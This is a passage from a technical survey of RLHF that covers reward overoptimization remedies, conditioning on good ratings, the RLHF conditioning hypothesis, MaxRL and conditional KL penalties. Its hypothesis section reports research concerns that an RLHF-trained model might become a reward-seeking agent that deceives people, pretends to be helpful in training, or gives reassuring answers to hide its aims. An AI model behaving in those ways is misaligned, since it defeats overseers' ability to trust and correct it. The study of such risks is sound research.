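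The bounded target may not be the main reason for PAR's success. In the example, E takes over once β falls below about 0.025, even with win rates as rewards. Fu and colleagues emphasize that bounded rewards stabilize PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, and they saw a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic.

Bounding the reward also discards information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its rewards were clipped, they would not reflect the full size of very large gains or losses, so the agent would have no incentive to take that size into account.

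#### Ensembles and other penalties

Averaging several reward models dilutes an error that only one of them makes. Using the lowest score removes an overestimate if at least one model avoids it, but also penalizes good responses that one model underrates. If all five models made the same mistake about E, neither rule would change the target. This is a serious limitation because reward models trained on the same comparisons may well share errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also notes that larger reward models and more data can reduce the problem, but scaling up isn't always feasible.

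One can also replace the KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes preference optimization based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. With a penalty of β/2 times this divergence, the target multiplies each reference probability by (r(y) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so a reward of 20 is no longer overwhelming.

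Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting the related Rényi divergences keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit fails, although a finite proxy reward does not guarantee true value.

#### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons can correct the reward itself, whereas the other remedies only limit the effect of an error. About two in a million pairs from the reference model include E, so annotators would almost never see it there, but they would see it often in pairs from the trained model once training has made E common.

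If engineers drew both responses in each new pair from the RLHF target for β = 1, 99.2% of pairs would contain two copies of E and provide no information. If they drew one response from the reference model instead, almost every pair would compare E with an ordinary response. Keeping the old comparisons is also important, because the new ones provide little information about how A, B, C and D compare with one another.

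Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated collection of comparisons with a 410-million-parameter language model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. In each of four rounds, they labeled new responses, retrained the reward model and optimized the language model again. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

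Restarting each round from the original supervised model was also robust, while runs that continued from an overoptimized model often failed to recover. A corrected reward model lowers E's probability in the new target distribution, but training still has to move the language model to that distribution.

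## Conditioning a language model on a good rating

The RLHF target for β = 1 is what remains when the reference model's responses go through a test that A, B, C and D pass with probabilities 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, as an earlier section showed. If the test is a rater who marks responses good or bad, the target is

P(y | good) = π0(y) · P(good | y) / P(good).

On this view, preferred data are what the reference model would write, given that someone rates it good.

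### What a rating adds to a score

A probability can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from errors like the one in the previous section, where a reward model gave the bad response E a score of 20. If a rater always mistakes E for a good response, its probability of a good rating is 1, the same as for C and D. E then appears about twice in a million responses at β = 1 and five times in a million at β = 0.1, instead of nearly always.

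*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends having people estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Where that isn't possible, it suggests at least using a bounded reward.

The protection depends on good responses having ratings close to 1. If raters approved of A, B, C and D half as often, giving them ratings of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, the target without E wouldn't change. But E would have twice the rating of C, and at β = 0.1 it would make up 0.5% of responses. Comparisons can't distinguish these two sets of ratings, because Bradley–Terry fitting recovers only their ratios.

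Setting β = 0.5 is equivalent to conditioning on two good ratings only if the ratings are independent given the response. If A's 25% means that a quarter of raters like it, two randomly chosen raters will both like it one time in sixteen. But suppose the 25% is the chance that a claim in A is true, and every rater can check the claim. Then the raters always agree, so a second rating adds no evidence. The correct target is still the one for β = 1, because lowering β to 0.5 would count the same evidence twice.

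With a yes-or-no rule, such as Korbak, Perez and Buckley's ban on swear words, every rating is 0 or 1. The value of β then has no effect, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

Huang and colleagues turn a bounded reward into a rating by rescaling it linearly, without exponentiating, so that the lowest possible reward becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If rewards can run from 0 to 1.386, the ratings in the example are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and conditioning the reference model on them gives (0, 0.429, 0.429, 0.143). If the lowest possible reward is −1.386 instead, the result is (0.370, 0.333, 0.222, 0.074). The four responses have the same rewards in both cases, so the choice of scale, much like β in RLHF, affects how far the result moves from the reference model.

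Conditioning on a good rating also differs from maximizing the chance of getting one. Similarly, when users' tastes split 60/40, a model that matches the split satisfies fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer.

### Training on labeled text

A model can learn the conditional distribution directly from labeled text. Engineers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each text, train on all of it in the usual way, and supply the "good" marker when they want output. In the example, the model would learn the distribution (0.263, 0.316, 0.316, 0.105) after the "good" marker and (0.714, 0.286, 0, 0) after the "bad" one. Mixing these in proportions of 47.5% and 52.5% recovers the reference model's distribution. With this method, the model also learns from the bad responses, which training on winners alone would discard.

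In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied this method, called conditional training, from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for each of three goals, which were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and its marker depended on whether the score was above a threshold. Labeling these short segments worked substantially better than labeling whole documents.

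"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and several other ways of using the same scores. Filtering dropped low-scoring documents. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of low-scoring segments. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's loss by e^(R/β), where R is the segment's score. The distribution it trains toward therefore has the same form as the RLHF target, with the training text as the reference distribution.

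"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" measured how much undesirable text each model produced and used divergence from GPT-3, a much more capable model, as a rough measure of general ability. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training was the only alternative to ordinary pretraining that offered one of the best available trade-offs between the two measures on all three tasks, although filtering achieved a better style score on the Python task.

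Conditional training from the start also matched or beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, sometimes dramatically. In the toxicity comparison, however, the fine-tuning stage used conditional training too, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, so the result supports labeling text early but doesn't show whether conditional training is better than RLHF. The models were tiny by current standards, and the scores came from programs rather than human comparisons.

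Labels can be more detailed than "good" or "bad". *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a software library for RLHF, describes fine-tuning on responses labeled with scores for several qualities, so that users can ask for a particular combination of scores. A decision transformer uses a numerical reward as the label. If it were trained on samples from the reference model in the example, asking for a reward of 0.693 would produce B, and asking for 1.386 would produce C and D in a ratio of 3 to 1.

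Asking for a reward of 5 would condition on something that never happened. Bayes' rule doesn't define the resulting distribution, so the output would depend on how the network extrapolates. Hubinger and colleagues like that decision transformers let users control the level of reward, but they warn that careless users could request far more than the model can reliably provide.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

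Korbak separates a mathematical claim about RLHF from a claim about real networks. The mathematical claim is that the optimum of the penalized objective is the reference model conditioned on evidence from the reward. The claim about real networks, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, is that RLHF produces a model that still predicts text as the pretrained model did, but as if it had received some additional evidence. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that RLHF might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward and may deceive people to get it.

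The distinction matters in situations unlike those in training, where a conditioned predictor would write what a helpful author would probably write. Engineers could therefore influence its behavior by choosing the evidence carefully, whereas an agent would keep pursuing its goal regardless of the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that, if the hypothesis is true, developers who use RLHF to build something other than a predictor might get a conditioned predictor anyway, with different safety properties from the ones they expected.

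#### Why the mathematics doesn't settle it

The two objectives are equivalent in that they have the same optimal output distribution for the prompts and rewards used in training. Two networks could match that distribution and still behave differently on new prompts.

For a single prompt, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because nearly any distribution is the RLHF target for some reward. For example, a model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is the reference model conditioned on a good rating from someone who approves of them at rates of 0.025, 0.083, 0.25 and 1. The hypothesis makes a real prediction only if the same fairly simple evidence has to explain the model's behavior on many prompts, including prompts outside the training data.

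Even then, several kinds of evidence may fit the training data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained to be helpful, which might behave as if the text came from a very helpful AI or from an AI pretending to be helpful. Both could earn the same reward in training but behave very differently later.

They also describe two ways RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a pretrained model has to predict people who plan ahead, so it may contain something that can plan. Training could repurpose that planning ability to choose the model's own outputs, and discard the parts that only served prediction. Second, an RLHF-trained model has to store in its parameters the kind of evidence that a prompt would supply from outside. If that evidence is complicated, training might more easily find an agent that has a simple goal and works out what raters want.

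Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think it is more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on the starting point, since RLHF starts from a model trained to predict. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, or penalizing divergence from the reference model, should also help preserve the model's general ability to predict.

#### Evidence from trained models

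Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models mostly began RLHF with a higher true score and did not gain much more from it. The conditioning hypothesis predicts this, because a larger model provides a better prior. But Hubinger and colleagues concede that other accounts would probably predict it too.

Mode collapse is evidence against the hypothesis, at least in its exact form. Conditioning keeps equally rated responses in the same ratio as in the reference model, but the model rewarded equally for answering 1 or 2 usually converged on one of them. Hubinger and colleagues think the direction of the KL divergence explains this collapse. They also think the collapse might be an advantage for safety, because a model with a broad distribution sometimes produces text no person would write. They still regard it as a warning that RLHF-trained models may depart from conditioning in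 other, more serious ways.

They propose several further tests. One is to look for a prompt, or a soft prompt (a set of input vectors found by training), that makes the pretrained model behave like the RLHF-trained one. Another is to check how easily a little fine-tuning restores the original model's predictions. A third is to ask models about topics like being shut down or acquiring resources, and compare their answers with people's. If an RLHF-trained model seemed much more like an agent than people do, that would count somewhat against the hypothesis, although the model might just be predicting an unusually goal-directed character. These questions couldn't rule out deception, since a deceptive model could give reassuring answers.

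#### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Conditioning can only change how often a model produces responses it could already produce. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reinforcement learning does more than this. The evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics, so it is only indirectly relevant to RLHF.

Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Huang and colleagues cite studies that report lower pass@k after training, including a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues on whether reinforcement learning takes reasoning beyond the base model. Li, Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern. If the base model solves more problems than the trained model when both have many attempts, reinforcement learning seems to have increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce, without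 adding new ones.

It is tempting to count this as support for the conditioning hypothesis, but exact conditioning would not lower pass@k. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under the RLHF target, the probability of success is

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β)),

which is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. Pass@k should therefore rise for every k. If it falls, training has lost solutions that conditioning would have kept, either on the problem itself or because training on other problems interfered.

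An apparently new ability is not clear evidence against conditioning either. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that solves the problem half the time would seem to have learned something new, yet the RLHF target reaches this success rate at a β of about 0.11. A convincing counterexample would need a solution so unlikely under the base model that no plausible amount of evidence from the reward could explain how common it became after training.

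### Conditioning the current model on success: MaxRL

For yes-or-no rewards, work from 2026 relates reinforcement learning to conditioning more directly. Let ρ be the probability that the current model π answers a prompt correctly, and let π⁺ be the current model conditioned on being correct. Every correct response has probability π(y)/ρ under π⁺, so the ratio of π⁺ to π is always 1/ρ, and

KL(π⁺ ‖ π) = −ln ρ.

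Huang and colleagues conclude that matching π⁺ by forward KL is the same as maximizing the logarithm of the success probability. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues had already proposed this objective, which they called MaxRL, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They derived it by treating correctness as an observation and looking for the parameters that make it most probable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes ρ itself. The two objectives are related by the series

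ln ρ = −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 − (1 − ρ)³/3 − …

The first term in the expansion of ln ρ is ρ − 1, which has the same gradient as ρ, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation of MaxRL. The approximation is good when the model usually succeeds but poor when it usually fails. At ρ = 0.2, the first term is −0.8, while ln ρ is −1.609. The later terms contain (1 − ρ)^k, the probability that k attempts all fail, so they reward at least one success in k attempts.

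The gradient of ln ρ is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ, which gives difficult prompts more weight. The table compares these weights with those of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The GRPO weights are for the case where this standard deviation is known exactly.

| Success probability | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | MaxRL, unlimited samples |
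|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 1 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 50 |

MaxRL requires only a small change to existing programs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct samples and divides by the total number of samples, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct ones. If 2 of 16 samples are correct, each correct one counts for 1/2 instead of 1/16. Tajwar and colleagues prove that with N samples, the average of this estimate is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. More samples therefore bring the objective itself closer to ln ρ, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) develops other objectives with the same exact match between the number of samples and the objective.

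Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL gave a better trade-off than GRPO and RLOO on every model and task they tried. On mathematics, MaxRL used repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers.

Forward KL normally encourages a model to cover its whole target, but not here, because the target changes with the model. Suppose C and D are the only correct responses. The unpenalized exact-gradient training described in an earlier section reached a success probability of 99%, with C 112 times as common as D. The MaxRL loss at that point is only 0.010. If the target had stayed fixed at the reference model's correct responses, (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25), the forward KL divergence would be 0.636, nearly all of it because D has become so rare.

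On any single prompt, the exact gradients of MaxRL and ordinary reinforcement learning point in the same direction, so both would produce this imbalance. If MaxRL preserves variety better, the main reason must be how it distributes training among prompts.

### How sampling noise reduces variety

That imbalance arises even without sampling noise, which Huang and colleagues identify as another cause of lost variety. They start with a case in which training should have no effect. A model generates responses, trains on all of them as if each had earned a good rating, and repeats the process. When every response receives a good rating, the rating provides no information, so conditioning on it leaves the distribution unchanged.

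Although the average update is zero, individual updates still change the model. Suppose a model gives two responses equal probability, and a noisy update moves it to 60/40 in either direction. The average probability of each response is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. The next batch comes from the changed model, so nothing pulls the distribution back. Training on samples from a fixed teacher can be just as noisy, but the teacher's samples keep correcting earlier errors. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that this loss of entropy requires both noise and a target that moves with the model.

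They prove that expected entropy cannot rise if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, and that it falls if the updates also vary. Concavity means that the average entropy at two points is no higher than the entropy halfway between them. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but not always in a network's parameters. For example, if two responses each have their own adjustable score, the condition holds only while the more common one has a probability below about 82%. Above that, small noisy updates slightly raise expected entropy. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every model will collapse to a single response.

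The experiments provide some support for the broader claim. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its entropy declined over time. They then reversed the sign, so that training lowered the probability of every sampled response. The average update is still zero, and the theorem again predicts a decline in entropy under the same condition, even though common responses are sampled most often and so are lowered most often. In the experiment, entropy often rose a little but occasionally dropped sharply, and the overall trend was downward.

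Huang and colleagues did not prove the result for reinforcement learning with real rewards, but they compared training with and without methods that reduce noise, such as subtracting the average reward. Entropy fell more slowly with these methods, although the final training rewards were similar. The slower fall fits their explanation, but some of the methods also rescale the updates, so reduced noise may not be the only reason.

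### Penalizing only changes among correct answers

Lower entropy doesn't always mean less variety among good answers. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) · H(π⁻),

where π⁻ is the model conditioned on being wrong and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether the answer is correct. If C and D are correct, the reference model's entropy is 1.142, and the entropy among its correct responses is 0.562. A model that produced only C and D, still in a ratio of 3 to 1, would have a total entropy of 0.562. Its entropy would have halved without any change in the variety of its correct answers. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones, so some decline is a normal result of becoming more accurate.

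They therefore propose conditional KL (CKL), a penalty on KL(π⁺ ‖ π0⁺), where π⁺ and π0⁺ are the trained and reference models conditioned on being correct. Suppose training raises the total probability of C and D from 20% to 90% without changing the 3-to-1 ratio of C to D or the ratio of A to B. The ordinary KL divergence from the reference model is then 1.146, but the conditional divergence is zero. If C had instead become 23 times as likely as D, the conditional divergence would be about 0.16.

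For any positive penalty strength, the optimum in this example is (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25), which is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on a correct answer. With the ordinary penalty, the optimum only approaches this distribution as β goes to zero, and a penalty that small does little to prevent collapse during training.

To estimate the penalty, engineers calculate ln [π(y)/π0(y)] for each correct response in a group and subtract the group's average. This lowers the reward for correct responses with an above-average log-ratio and raises it for those below average. Wrong responses get no penalty.

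Huang and colleagues tested CKL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. CKL with strength 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with strength 0.3, and it was consistently more accurate over up to 20 passes through the data. The model trained without any penalty was the most accurate on test problems similar to the training set, but it collapsed on the much harder problems of Apex2025. Across these tests, CKL did better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. These results are promising but preliminary, since they come from one small model and apparently a single random seed.

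The method also has no effect unless a group contains at least two correct responses. The main CKL experiments used groups of four. A model with a 20% success rate gets two or more correct answers in only 18% of groups, and a model with a 2% success rate does so in only 0.2%. CKL therefore gives little protection on difficult problems, where a model is most likely to lose rare solutions.

Huang and colleagues leave a detailed study of rewards with more than two values to future work. To use CKL with human comparisons, engineers would first have to choose the minimum reward-model score for a response to count as good, as they do when they set MARA's threshold.
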